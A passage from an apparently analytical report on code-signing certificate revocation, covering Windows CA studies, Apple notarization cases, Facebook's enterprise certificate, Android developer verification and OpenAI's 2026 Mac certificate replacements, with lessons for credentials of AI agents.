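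Some CAs then chose an effective date for revocation that was too late. In their detailed analysis, Kim and colleagues found 45 certificates with an effective date after the first known malware, which left 250 malicious files valid. The errors ranged from one to 1,019 days. They report higher counts in their summary of findings, with 62 certificates and 402 files. In the larger collection of certificates, 132 revocations took effect only after the certificate had expired, too late to invalidate any properly timestamped file.

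Even a prompt and correctly dated revocation could fail to reach the user. The researchers found 788 certificates that contained no address for a revocation list or a live query. Thirteen revocation lists were never reachable during the study, including one whose operator had closed that part of its business and let the web domain lapse. CAs also removed 278 revoked certificates from their lists. One CA explained that its system had been deleting entries when the certificates expired, which would have been harmless for websites. For another 19 certificates, the CA's list showed them as revoked while its live service reported them as valid, and Windows used the live service's result.

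Windows 7 and Windows 10 both failed open, accepting a file without warning the user when they couldn't check its certificate's status. The industry's rules said that software should treat such a file as unsigned. A browser that fails open is likely to get an answer next time, once the CA's server recovers, but many of the failures that Kim and colleagues found were permanent, so Windows would have kept accepting the files.

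### Three million malicious files

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem with far more data in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Their study covers 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files, each flagged by at least three antivirus engines. More than half were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, and the researchers based most of their results on the other 1,330,838 files, which were clearly malware.

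Most of the malware had worthless signatures, often copied from other software, and Windows warns users about these. The serious cases were the 228,206 files signed with certificates from publicly trusted CAs. These files look the same to a user as legitimate software. The researchers traced them to 11,797 certificates, of which CAs had revoked 2,072 (17.56%).

An earlier study, from 2017, found that CAs had revoked 27 of 111 misused certificates (24.32%), but that sample is too small to show that revocation has become less common. CAs seem to have improved in some respects. Most of the revocations that Zhao and colleagues found were for recent certificates, especially those issued after 2019. Older certificates were more likely to remain unrevoked, including one from 2013 that had signed 2,089 malware files.

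The researchers also checked the files with SignTool, Microsoft's program for verifying signatures, with revocation checks included. At the time of writing, 91,346 files still passed, or 40% of the malware signed with publicly trusted certificates. About 87,000 more had unrevoked certificates but didn't pass, probably largely because they had no timestamp and their certificates had expired. Antivirus software may still block a file that passes SignTool, but it does so by recognising the malware, and the signature hinders this by making the file look trustworthy.

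Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files, and found that CAs had set the revocation date too late for 322 of them (23.78%), leaving 2,792 malicious files valid. The CAs had used hard revocation for 941 of the certificates, and a hard revocation can't be dated too late, so all 322 errors must come from the other 413. When CAs picked a date partway through a certificate's life, they therefore set it too late in 78% of cases. This is a strong argument for hard revocation, even though it also invalidates legitimate files.

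### Whose name was on the certificate

People who sign malware can steal a publisher's key or deceive a CA into issuing them a certificate. Some apply in the name of a real company or person, and others invent a company. Zhao and colleagues could sort only 536 of the 11,797 certificates into these categories.

| How the abuser got the certificate | Certificates that signed malware | Average days from signing to first detection |
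|---|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key | 238 | 66 |
| Used a real identity | 184 | 25 |
| Invented an identity | 114 | 39 |
| Unknown | 11,261 | not given |

The last column measures the time from a file's signing to its first detection on VirusTotal, excluding any time the CA then took to revoke the certificate. Stolen keys probably go unnoticed for longer because the malware appears under an established publisher's name. The publishers didn't seem to notice the thefts either, since they kept signing harmless files with 77.78% of the stolen certificates. Most of them would therefore have faced the backdating problem from the March example.

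Stolen keys are the largest identified group, but the two kinds of false identity together account for 298 of the 536 certificates, or 56%. That percentage is uncertain. The researchers relied on the reasons CAs give for revocations, and CAs had given a clear reason for only about a fifth of the revoked certificates that had signed malware. The researchers then applied these reasons to other certificates with the same key or a similar name. These results provide little information about the 95% of certificates in the last row, most of which no CA has revoked.

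The division between stolen and invented identities is also approximate. When a CA's stated reason suggested that it should never have issued the certificate, Zhao and colleagues looked for the company in OpenCorporates, a large database of registered companies. They counted the identity as stolen if the company was listed and as invented if it wasn't. They checked 50 companies by hand and found that the database covered 90% of them, so some "invented" companies are probably real. This method would also count a registered company that knowingly signed malware under its own name as a victim of identity theft, which is a serious weakness for deciding whom to hold accountable.

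The researchers could count only malware that antivirus engines recognised, so they would have missed the most sophisticated attacks. They also started from malicious files, so their results don't show how likely a signed Windows program is to be malware.

The industry has responded to key theft mainly by requiring publishers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, which makes the keys much harder to copy. Zhao and colleagues count this among the notable improvements since 2017. But their "stolen key" category includes attackers who got into a publisher's signing machine, and who may be able to use the key without copying it. Hardware also doesn't help if the attacker adds malicious code before the publisher signs, as happened at SolarWinds, which a later section covers. If an impostor obtains the certificate, the hardware protects the impostor's key, and Zhao and colleagues saw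 a noticeable increase in certificates obtained under false identities. They blame CAs for weak identity checks.

Revoking one certificate doesn't necessarily stop its holder from getting another. In one case, the CA Sectigo hard-revoked two certificates that had signed malware, and the same abuser then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under false identities. The CA/Browser Forum's rules forbid a CA to issue a new certificate to anyone it has found to have deliberately signed malicious code, but a CA can apply this rule only if it recognises the applicant. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of certificates, each apparently belonging to a single holder, in which CAs had revoked some certificates and left others active. An agent operator that had lost its credentials for misconduct could also try to get new ones under a false identity.

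### Certificates that can't be revoked

CAs can no longer revoke some of the misused certificates, which Zhao and colleagues call "ghost certificates". By default, Windows expects the signature on a revocation list to come from the same CA certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once that CA certificate expires, the CA can't issue a revocation that Windows will accept, but timestamped malware still passes verification.

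Of the 9,725 misused certificates that no CA had revoked, 3,789 (38.96%) met the conditions for a ghost certificate. In most cases the CA's own certificate had expired, and 411 of the certificates came from CAs that had closed. One major CA confirmed to the researchers that it couldn't revoke a certificate they had reported because its own CA certificate had expired. That CA follows a European standard that calls for CAs to destroy the private keys of expired CA certificates. Destroying the keys is a sensible precaution against theft, but it makes later revocation impossible.

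The holder of one of the ghost certificates, issued in 2016, used it to sign more than 60 harmless files before turning to malware. Shortly before the certificate expired, it was used to sign a file that researchers have linked to APT27, a hacking group. Windows blocks that file, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes the Windows signature check.

The number of ghost certificates will grow as more CA certificates expire. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft should let CAs sign revocations with a separate key, which they could replace when necessary. Until then, a CA can revoke a misused certificate only if it discovers the misuse before its own certificate expires. This would work poorly for agents if anyone wanted to withdraw trust in an old release that was still running.

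### Fox Tempest's three-day certificates

Microsoft did well in the comparison of certificate authorities by Zhao and colleagues. Malware made up a small share of the files signed with its certificates, and the researchers thought the company might be highly effective at preventing abuse. Their data ended in 2024, and by May 2025 a criminal group was obtaining certificates from Microsoft's signing service and using them to sign other people's malware.

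Microsoft calls the group Fox Tempest. Customers paid it thousands of dollars and sent it their malware, and it returned the files with valid signatures. It didn't attack victims itself. One customer, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, used the service to sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams. According to *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, Microsoft's announcement of legal action, Vanilla Tempest has targeted schools and hospitals, and malware signed through the service infected thousands of machines.

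The certificates came from Artifact Signing, a Microsoft service for software publishers, and each was valid for only 72 hours. Fox Tempest created more than a thousand of them. Applicants have to pass an identity check, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed it using stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The legal announcement differs slightly, describing a mixture of fabricated identities and impersonation of legitimate organisations.

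Microsoft revoked over a thousand certificates that it attributed to the group. In May 2026 it unsealed a lawsuit in New York, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft also saw the group trying to move its customers to another company's signing service.

A 72-hour certificate, close to what Langley proposed for websites in 2011, would also work well against a stolen signing key. In the March example, a three-day certificate would have expired by 4 March, so the thief couldn't have used it to sign malware on 10 March. The publisher would have signed version 2 with a new certificate, and if it had also changed its key, the thief couldn't have used that certificate either. Even if the thief had signed something on 2 March, a hard revocation would have invalidated at most three days of the publisher's releases.

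Microsoft issued certificates to Fox Tempest, so the group did not need to steal a key. When a certificate expired, the group could request another as a customer that had already passed the identity check. It set up hundreds of accounts and obtained more than a thousand certificates, so some accounts must have received more than one. A CA can refuse to renew a certificate only if it knows that something is wrong with the customer.

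Expiry probably didn't disable the malware either, because the group could have timestamped its signatures. Microsoft's accounts of the case don't mention timestamps, but timestamping would explain why it was worth revoking certificates that lasted only three days. The certificates would also have expired long before anyone was likely to notice the malware. In the data from Zhao and colleagues, files signed under a stolen identity went undetected for 25 days on average, about three weeks longer than these certificates lasted.

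Short-lived credentials for agents would have the same strength and weakness. If the hotel's agent used a token that lasted an hour, a thief who copied it would soon have to steal another. But a dishonest operator registered under another firm's name would receive a new token every hour until somebody discovered the deception and closed the account.

The names on Fox Tempest's certificates didn't help find the people responsible, and some may have belonged to victims of identity theft. Microsoft instead linked the group to ransomware gangs by analysing cryptocurrency payments. A pledge like the one Authenticode's designers relied on wouldn't help either, because a pledge made under a false identity binds either nobody or a company that doesn't know about it.

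### When the algorithm ages

A signature that has to last for decades also depends on its algorithm staying secure. If someone found a practical way to produce valid signatures without the private key, they could forge a publisher's signature on any file. If the timestamp authority used the same algorithm, they could also forge a timestamp from before the revocation's effective date, so revoking the publisher's certificate would not invalidate the forged signature.

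The makers of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, forged a certificate by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an old hash function. It had become possible to construct two different inputs with the same MD5 hash. Zhao and colleagues note that such attacks have been largely impractical since Microsoft deprecated MD5 certificates in 2013.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their joint statement names no algorithms and doesn't mention code signing, so it isn't evidence that Windows signatures are broken. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several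 years earlier than they had intended.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order had moved the deadline for federal agencies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster too. Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. The agency stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as choosing a strong one, because systems bought today may depend on the same cryptography for years.

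The replacements may have weaknesses of their own. Otto describes separate research in which Anthropic found weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Anthropic said the research didn't break either standard in practice but made the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use.

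A website can change its signature algorithm whenever it renews its certificate, but a signed program keeps the one its publisher chose at release. If that algorithm becomes unsafe, the publisher has to sign the program again, which won't happen if the company has closed. Signed records have a similar problem. If the hotel sued the procurement firm five years after the chairs arrived, and by then anyone could forge the signatures on the agent's logs, those signatures would be poor evidence.

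## Apple notarization: approval before release and withdrawal after it

The certificate authorities (CAs) that serve Windows publishers usually don't see the programs their customers sign, and they depend on Windows to enforce a revocation. On the Mac, Apple issues the certificates, scans the programs and writes the software that checks both. Apple introduced the scanning step, called notarization, in 2018 for Mac software distributed outside its App Store, and macOS has required it by default since Catalina in 2019.

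### From upload to ticket

To get an app notarized, a developer needs an account with Apple and a Developer ID certificate from Apple. The developer signs the finished app with the matching private key, includes a timestamp and uploads the app. According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, an automated service then scans the app for malicious content and signature problems, usually in less than an hour. If it finds none, it issues a "ticket", which Apple publishes online and the developer can also attach ("staple") to the app.

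When a user first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks the signature and looks for the ticket. If both are in order, the user sees a message that Apple has checked the app and decides whether to open it. If there is no ticket, macOS blocks the app. The user can still click "Open Anyway" in the Mac's settings, unless an employer manages the Mac and has disabled that option.

Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains that the signature shows nobody has tampered with the app since the developer signed it. The notarization ticket shows that Apple received a copy, scanned it for known malware and found none. Anyone in the distribution chain can submit an app for notarization, so the ticket alone doesn't identify the developer.

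Apps in the App Store go through a fuller process, in which Apple reviews each one before accepting it, signs it, and can remove it from the store later, according to Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*. Apple tells developers that notarization "is not App Review". Its malware scan isn't designed to catch an app that takes people's money and does nothing useful. According to the Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, fraudulent apps are commonly notarized, and some have come from the App Store too.

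### Withdrawing a single file

If a notarized app turns out to be malicious, Apple can revoke the developer's certificate, which may affect everything the developer signed with it. Apple can also withdraw approval from that app alone by issuing a "revocation ticket" that identifies it by its hash. Apple's *Notarization* explains that Apple sends these tickets to Macs much more often than it can update XProtect, its built-in malware detector. The original ticket stays attached to the app, but the revocation ticket overrides it the next time someone opens the app, and macOS may then block the app as malware even if it ran the day before.

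The revocation ticket is stored on the Mac, like Firefox's downloaded list, so Gatekeeper can check it offline if the Mac received it before losing its connection. Because Gatekeeper checks the ticket when an app launches, revocation doesn't stop an app that is already running.

Revoking tickets also eases the problem of choosing a revocation date. In the earlier Windows example, any date early enough to invalidate the thief's malware also invalidated the publisher's version 2. Apple keeps an audit trail of the software notarized under each key, so the publisher can look for releases it doesn't recognise and ask Apple to revoke their tickets. Apple doesn't need to pick a date, and version 2 keeps working.

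The trail resembles the log that Kim and colleagues proposed for Windows, except that it is private and macOS already rejects, by default, files that Apple has never scanned. Someone still has to recognise which release is malicious.

An agent vendor that signed 65 weekly releases could use this system to withdraw a single bad one. The vendor couldn't use it to stop one customer's misbehaving agent, because every customer running that release has a file with the same hash.

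### Shlayer's return

On 28 August 2020, Peter Dantini noticed that a website whose address resembled that of Homebrew, a popular tool for Mac developers, was pushing fake Adobe Flash Player updates. Such updates were common, and macOS normally blocked them because they weren't notarized, but Apple had notarized the ones on this site.

Dantini told Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who writes at Objective-See. Wardle identified the files as Shlayer, which installs adware. As far as he knew, it was the first malicious code to get through notarization. The security company Kaspersky had described Shlayer as the most prevalent malware on Macs.

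Wardle reported the files, and Apple revoked the certificates the same day. By Sunday 30 August, the campaign was distributing nearly identical new files, also notarized, that were signed under another developer's name. The new signature was timestamped Friday afternoon, Hawaii time, which Wardle thought was probably after Apple's first response. The files from Friday had already used two names, so the attackers seem to have kept spare identities ready. MacRumors counted at least two mistaken approvals in *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020).

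Apple's withdrawal was fast, but it cost the attackers very little. If a new developer identity cost them $1,000 and brought in $800 a day, they would lose money only if Apple revoked it within 30 hours of the first victim, even if the first report came later. Better identity checks would raise the cost of a new identity, and better scanning would shorten the time to revocation.

Wardle also worried that notarization could leave users worse off, because people who trust Apple's approval may be less careful with an approved app.

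### Notarized malware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Jamf, which sells security and management software for Apple devices, have since found several more cases. The longest-lived was a backdoor that Saljooki and Zirnhelt found on VirusTotal and describe in *ChillyHell* (2025). Apple had notarized it in 2021, and the approval was still active in 2025. A copy had been publicly available on Dropbox throughout. In 2023 the security company Mandiant had described the same malware in a private report, which included a sample signed by the same developer account. Saljooki and Zirnhelt don't say whether Apple had seen that report. Apple revoked the certificates quickly once Jamf contacted it.

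*From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, December 2025) described a notarized version of MacSync Stealer, which steals passwords and other data. The notarized app fetched the harmful part from a server only after the user opened it, so Apple's scan probably had little to find. Only one antivirus engine recognised some of the samples. Apple revoked the certificate after Jamf reported the developer account. Xhaflaire saw the attack as part of a wider trend and noted that the makers of Odyssey, another data stealer, had adopted similar methods.

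The most recent case is CrashStealer, which reached users through a notarized installer for a fake collaboration app called Werkbit. iTnews' *Apple-notarised CrashStealer malware poses as macOS crash-reporting app* reports that the attackers had registered an Apple developer account in a person's name, and that Apple revoked the account's signing credentials after Jamf reported it. *CrashStealer* (Xhaflaire, 2026) dates both the installer and the Werkbit website to about late June, and Jamf published its findings on 13 July, so the approved installer was in use for about three weeks at most before the public heard of it. Revoking the installer doesn't remove the malware from Macs where the installer had already run, because the malware is a separate program.

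The first half of the Shlayer pattern still holds: Apple approves malware, an outside researcher reports it, and Apple revokes the certificate. It is less certain that attackers still return quickly under a new name. None of Jamf's reports describes such a return, although Jamf found five other domains resembling Werkbit's, which suggests that the attackers planned to continue. These cases can't show how often notarization fails, because they all come from one security company and include only the malware it found.

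Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, called notarization "security theater" in 2019 and repeated the charge after the MacSync report. A week later he partly changed his mind (Tsai 2025, *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware*). He had been thinking about XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into apps without their developers' knowledge. He argued that scanning does little to stop someone who controls an app from hiding something in it, but can stop an honest developer from accidentally passing on known malware. He still doubted that this benefit was worth the trouble notarization causes.

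Johnson's distinction applies to agents too. A scan before release might catch a known malicious component that a careless vendor had built into an agent. It would do much less to control what the agent does after release, because even a benign agent is like the MacSync app in that its program is fixed at release but much of its behaviour depends on text it fetches later.

There is evidence that notarization hinders criminals. *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature* (Snell, 2026), which draws on a conversation with Apple's security team, reports that scammers responded to notarization by coaching users through bypassing Gatekeeper's warnings. Apple made those steps more onerous, and most of the scammers switched to persuading people to paste commands into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. Apple added warnings there too, in macOS 26.4. Scammers would hardly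 have gone to this effort if they could easily get all their malware notarized. But they have kept finding victims, and AppleInsider's *Mac malware doesn't need a security flaw when users do the work* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use browser scams to trick people into bypassing Apple's protections.

### The outage of November 2020

Apple's checks have also stopped legitimate software. After Apple released macOS Big Sur in November 2020, many users couldn't open their apps for several hours because the apps hung on launch, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Memory Holes Promise of OCSP Preference*. macOS was using OCSP, a live query that browsers have since largely abandoned, to check with Apple whether developers' certificates were still valid, and the queries were failing. Even a check designed to fail open can cause this if it waits too long for an answer.

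The outage drew attention to the queries. In a blog post, "Your Computer Isn't Yours", Jeffrey Paul pointed out that they were unencrypted, so internet providers could read them. According to MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020), Apple responded that it had never combined data from these checks with information about users or their devices. Apple also promised to introduce an encrypted protocol for checking certificates, strong protection against server failures, and a setting to let users opt out over the following year.

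Apple kept most of these promises. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022), Apple immediately increased how long a Mac stores an answer from five minutes to 12 hours. By early 2022 the checks were encrypted and the service seemed more robust. But Apple never added the opt-out, and by late September 2023 it had deleted the whole list of promises from its support page, as Tsai (2023) noted in *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference*.

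The 12-hour cache makes an outage much less disruptive, but it also slows withdrawal. A Mac that checked a certificate just before Apple revoked it could keep accepting it for 12 hours, whereas previously it would have checked again within five minutes. Caching the validity of an agent's token at a tool gateway involves the same tradeoff, and 12 hours would be far too long for an agent that places an order every few minutes.

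The digital rights group EFF thought it would be unfair to expect a new protocol immediately, and said Apple had kept the queries on because they help keep out malicious software. It also wanted experienced users to have more control over the traffic. An opt-out would have provided that control, but it would also have given scammers another setting they could persuade people to change.

### Facebook's enterprise certificate

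Facebook's case is the clearest example of revocation used as a sanction because Facebook, unlike Shlayer's makers, could not replace a revoked identity over a weekend.

Apple issues "enterprise" certificates that let companies install internal apps on their employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. Facebook used its certificate to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. From 2016 it paid teenagers and adults $20 a month to install the app, which collected detailed data from their phones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). Some users were as young as 13. Apple had already stopped Facebook from gathering data through Onavo, a VPN app.

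After the news site TechCrunch exposed the programme, Apple revoked the certificate. On 30 January 2019, Facebook's employees found that their apps for getting around, ordering lunch and testing new software no longer worked (TidBITS, *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations*, 2019). Test versions of Messenger and Instagram also failed, and Engadget (2019) reported that the problem had become "critical" inside the company. Facebook argued that it hadn't kept the app secret, that under 5% of the participants were teenagers, and that all the teenagers had signed parental consent forms. Facebook had already decided to end the programme when Apple revoked the certificate, so the revocation served mainly as a punishment.

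Apple blocked Google's internal apps the same week for a similar offence. It had restored both companies' apps by 1 February, according to *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019).

The sanction worked because Apple knew exactly who held the certificate, and Facebook could hardly apply for another without being recognized. Facebook also depended on the certificate every day. Its employees had no equivalent of the Mac's "Open Anyway" button, since Apple controls what can run on an iPhone much more strictly than what can run on a Mac. In Feigenbaum and colleagues' terms, the violation led directly to a loss for the violator, although two days without internal apps may have been a small loss in exchange for three years of data.

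The three-year delay is also a reason not to credit the certificate too much. The signature had connected the app to Facebook since 2016, but this had no consequences until journalists investigated.

The revocation hurt many people who had nothing to do with Facebook Research, because one certificate covered all of Facebook's internal apps. That breadth also made the penalty effective. If the procurement firm in the hotel example ran all its agents on one certificate, the threat of losing it would be a strong reason to supervise them properly, but revoking it would halt orders for every customer. Separate credentials for each agent would let the firm stop the one buying chairs, but losing one of those would barely hurt the firm. An accountability system probably needs both a narrow credential for stopping an agent and a broader registration whose loss would seriously hurt the operator.

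Apple wrote the rule, decided that Facebook had broken it and imposed the penalty. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability, but Apple was not a neutral forum. Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019) described the revocation as an escalation in a "tug-of-war over privacy" between the two companies.

### Android's register of developers

Google is building a system for Android that registers developers without approving the content of their apps. A developer proves their identity to Google and registers their apps, which ties each app to a verified name. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* presents this as a way to make it harder for malicious developers to distribute apps.

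Google (2026) set 30 September 2026 as the start date for developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. At first, the requirement applies to apps from participating stores, which include Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google's *Android developer verification* schedules the worldwide expansion for 2027, when the requirement will extend to all apps on certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services. That would cover more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by the app store F-Droid cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

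Most developers have little to do, because Google has already registered more than 99% of the apps from verified developers on its own store. People can still install unregistered apps with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for programmers, or through an "advanced flow" designed for experienced users.

Registration alone wouldn't have stopped Shlayer or CrashStealer, since both carried a developer name that Apple had on file. Google's system will deter malware makers only if its identity checks are harder to get around than those of the Windows CAs, which issued many certificates under false identities. But an honest developer who ships something harmful will be easy to find.

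Registering the developer suits agents better than scanning the product. An operator may rewrite its agent's instructions several times a day and couldn't submit every version for approval, but the operator's name rarely changes. Of the six tests, a register like Google's would help with attribution and perhaps with consequence, but not with configuration, because it wouldn't record which instructions the agent was following when it ordered the chairs.

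### One company in control

Apple revoked Shlayer's certificates on the day it learned of them, while the median delay for misused Windows certificates in the study by Kim and colleagues was 38 days. The comparison favours Apple, because it sets one well-publicised case against a large sample and counts Apple's delay from the report, not from the first detection. ChillyHell, by contrast, stayed approved for four years. Still, Apple has an advantage once it knows about a problem, because it can decide on its own and every Mac that receives the decision enforces it. DigiCert had to deal with browser makers, regulators and a court before it could revoke its customers' certificates.

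Apple's control covers only software that uses Apple's checks. In October 2026, attackers compromised web certificates from the CA eMudhra. *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (Oakley, 2026) explains that Apple blocked them within days for software that relies on macOS to check certificates. Command-line tools such as curl, which comes with macOS but keeps its own list of trusted CAs, did not get the fix until 9 November on recent versions of macOS and 20 November on older ones. Most browsers other than Safari needed a fix from their own makers. An agent that downloads web pages with curl would have accepted the bad certificates for weeks after Safari on the same Mac began rejecting them.

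This control makes users dependent on Apple. When one service failed, people around the world couldn't open their software, and Apple later dropped an opt-out it had promised, without explanation. Outsiders also can't easily judge the scanning. Malwarebytes complained in *Apple’s notarization process fails to protect* that nobody outside Apple really understands how it works.

The Mac's main safeguard against Apple's power is that users can overrule it. Snell recalls a member of Apple's security team promising in 2018 that the company would never stop Mac users from running whatever code they wanted, and he thinks Apple has kept that promise. The same freedom lets scammers persuade people to bypass the warnings. On the iPhone, Apple has much more power to protect users and punish developers, and developers have fewer alternatives if Apple makes a mistake.

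No single company has this kind of control over the hotel's purchasing agent. The supplier, the payment service and the model company each decide separately whether to accept its requests, so none of them could withdraw it everywhere at once. Agents that run as Mac apps are an exception, because Apple's checks apply to them as to any other Mac program. This became a practical problem for OpenAI in 2026.

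## OpenAI's Mac certificate in 2026: revoking the signature on a shipped agent

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had to replace the certificate that identified it as the publisher of four Mac programs: the ChatGPT app, the Atlas web browser, and two versions of Codex, an agent that writes and edits code. One version of Codex is a desktop app, and the other, Codex CLI, runs from the command line. The signed Codex program on a user's Mac is a client directed by a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. Revoking the certificate would therefore withdraw only one part of an agent that customers had already installed.

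### A bad update in the signing workflow

The incident began with Axios, a free library that programs use to make web requests. It is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. In late March, attackers whom security experts have linked to North Korea took over a lead maintainer's account and published malicious versions of the library. These were available for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine.

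According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions of Axios on 31 March. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and to the material used to notarize the apps, meaning to have Apple scan and approve them.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. The company didn't publish the detailed timings, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. OpenAI hired a forensics firm and treated the certificate as stolen anyway.

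OpenAI blamed its own configuration. The workflow identified one of its components by a label that can point to different code over time, when it should have used the hash of a specific version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious version, which was available for three hours.

### Thirty-eight days

A thief with the certificate and its private key could have made fake OpenAI apps that devices accepted as real (Axios, *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare*, 2026). OpenAI first worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the certificate and released new versions of its apps signed with a new one. On 10 April it announced the problem and asked Mac users to update. It scheduled full revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure.

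Stopping notarization first made the delay tolerable. Apple checks signing and notarization separately, so it can block new notarizations under a certificate while existing apps keep working. A thief could still have produced a validly signed fake ChatGPT app, but macOS would have blocked it by default because Apple hadn't notarized it. OpenAI also reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found only ones it expected, so nobody seems to have got a fake notarized before the block.

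Revoking the certificate immediately would have stopped many people from opening genuine apps. It could also have made the problem harder to fix, because OpenAI was relying on the apps' built-in updaters, which can't run if the app won't open.

Some invented numbers show how much the notarization block mattered. Suppose a million Macs had old versions on 10 April and 95% of them updated by 8 May. Waiting until then to revoke the certificate would spare 950,000 people an interruption. Suppose also that there was a 5% chance that the thief had the key, and that 2,000 people would then override the macOS warning and open a fake app before 8 May. The expected number of victims would be 100, so waiting would be better unless one infection was as bad as 9,500 interruptions. Without the notarization block, the fake would open like any other app. If 200,000 people installed it, the expected number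 of victims would be 10,000, and waiting would be worse if an infection did more harm than 95 interruptions, as password-stealing malware easily could.

The remaining danger was that a scammer would persuade people to override the warning, though overriding it takes some effort. *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (Tsai, 2024) quotes Jason Snell's complaint that he had to open the Mac's settings, confirm his choice again and enter his password. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse, but that would have protected only people who encountered the fake after someone had noticed it.

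Scammers could also impersonate OpenAI without its certificate. In August 2026, criminals set up fake Codex download pages and promoted them through sponsored search results (Mascellino, 2026, *Fake Codex Download Uses Google Sites to Deliver macOS Malware*). According to TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex*, the pages tricked people into pasting commands into Terminal that ran the malware. A new certificate can't protect users from this attack if they never open a signed app.

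### Old copies in the Trash

OpenAI had told users that revocation would block "new downloads and launches" of apps signed with the old certificate, but elsewhere in the same post mentioned only "first-time launches". Apple's *Certificates* likewise warns that users can no longer install apps signed with a revoked Developer ID certificate. Someone who had used Codex for months might reasonably have expected the installed copy to keep working.

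macOS labelled old copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas as malware and moved them to the Trash. heise's *Alleged malware* reports that the warning sometimes appeared right after a restart, without the user opening anything, and that heise's own staff saw it with Atlas. AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* reports similar complaints from users around the world who had missed or ignored OpenAI's requests to update.

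heise inferred that the revocation had caused the warnings, and the dates fit. In Matiello11 (2026), in *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, a post of 10 May on Apple's support forum, a user describes losing the browser two days earlier. AppleInsider recommended reinstalling the apps, but Matiello11 had already downloaded the installer again from OpenAI's website, and macOS had deleted that too.

Apple may have withdrawn the old apps' notarization as well as revoking the certificate. Apple's *Understand how XProtect works* explains that XProtect, its malware detector, scans apps only when they first launch, when they change, or when Apple updates the detector's rules. Blocking an app by withdrawing its notarization isn't limited to those times, which would explain why the block reached copies people had used for months.

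The warning was false, because the old apps were genuine and OpenAI had found no sign that anyone had altered them. It also omitted who had withdrawn the app and why. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a developer who found Codex in the Trash suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple engineer didn't want to speak for another company and only posted a link to OpenAI's explanation. If agents' credentials are to support accountability, a revocation should come with a reason. A customer whose purchasing agent stops working needs to know whether the operator is under investigation or has just changed its keys.

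### A second certificate

The replacement certificate lasted about two months. According to OpenAI's account in 9to5Mac's *PSA*, attackers compromised TanStack, another widely used open-source library, on 11 May, three days after the first revocation. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers stole a limited set of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, but the company didn't say whether the attackers had taken them. OpenAI again found no signed malware.

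OpenAI again responded in stages. It stopped new notarizations, asked Mac users to update for the second time in about a month, and scheduled full revocation for 12 June. Since the first incident, it had been introducing protections, including a minimum age for new packages, but the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI said those settings would have prevented the download.

The case for waiting was weaker this time, because the attackers had certainly stolen something. If there was a 50% chance that they had the key, the expected number of victims in the invented example would rise from 100 to 1,000, and waiting would be right only if an infection was no worse than 950 interruptions. Waiting still seems defensible for Mac apps. But OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, iOS and Android were also exposed, and Windows doesn't require Apple-style approval before a program runs, so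 stopping notarization wouldn't block malware signed with a stolen Windows key. OpenAI said it was re-signing all its apps with new certificates and that Windows users didn't need to do anything, but it gave a revocation date only for the Mac certificate.

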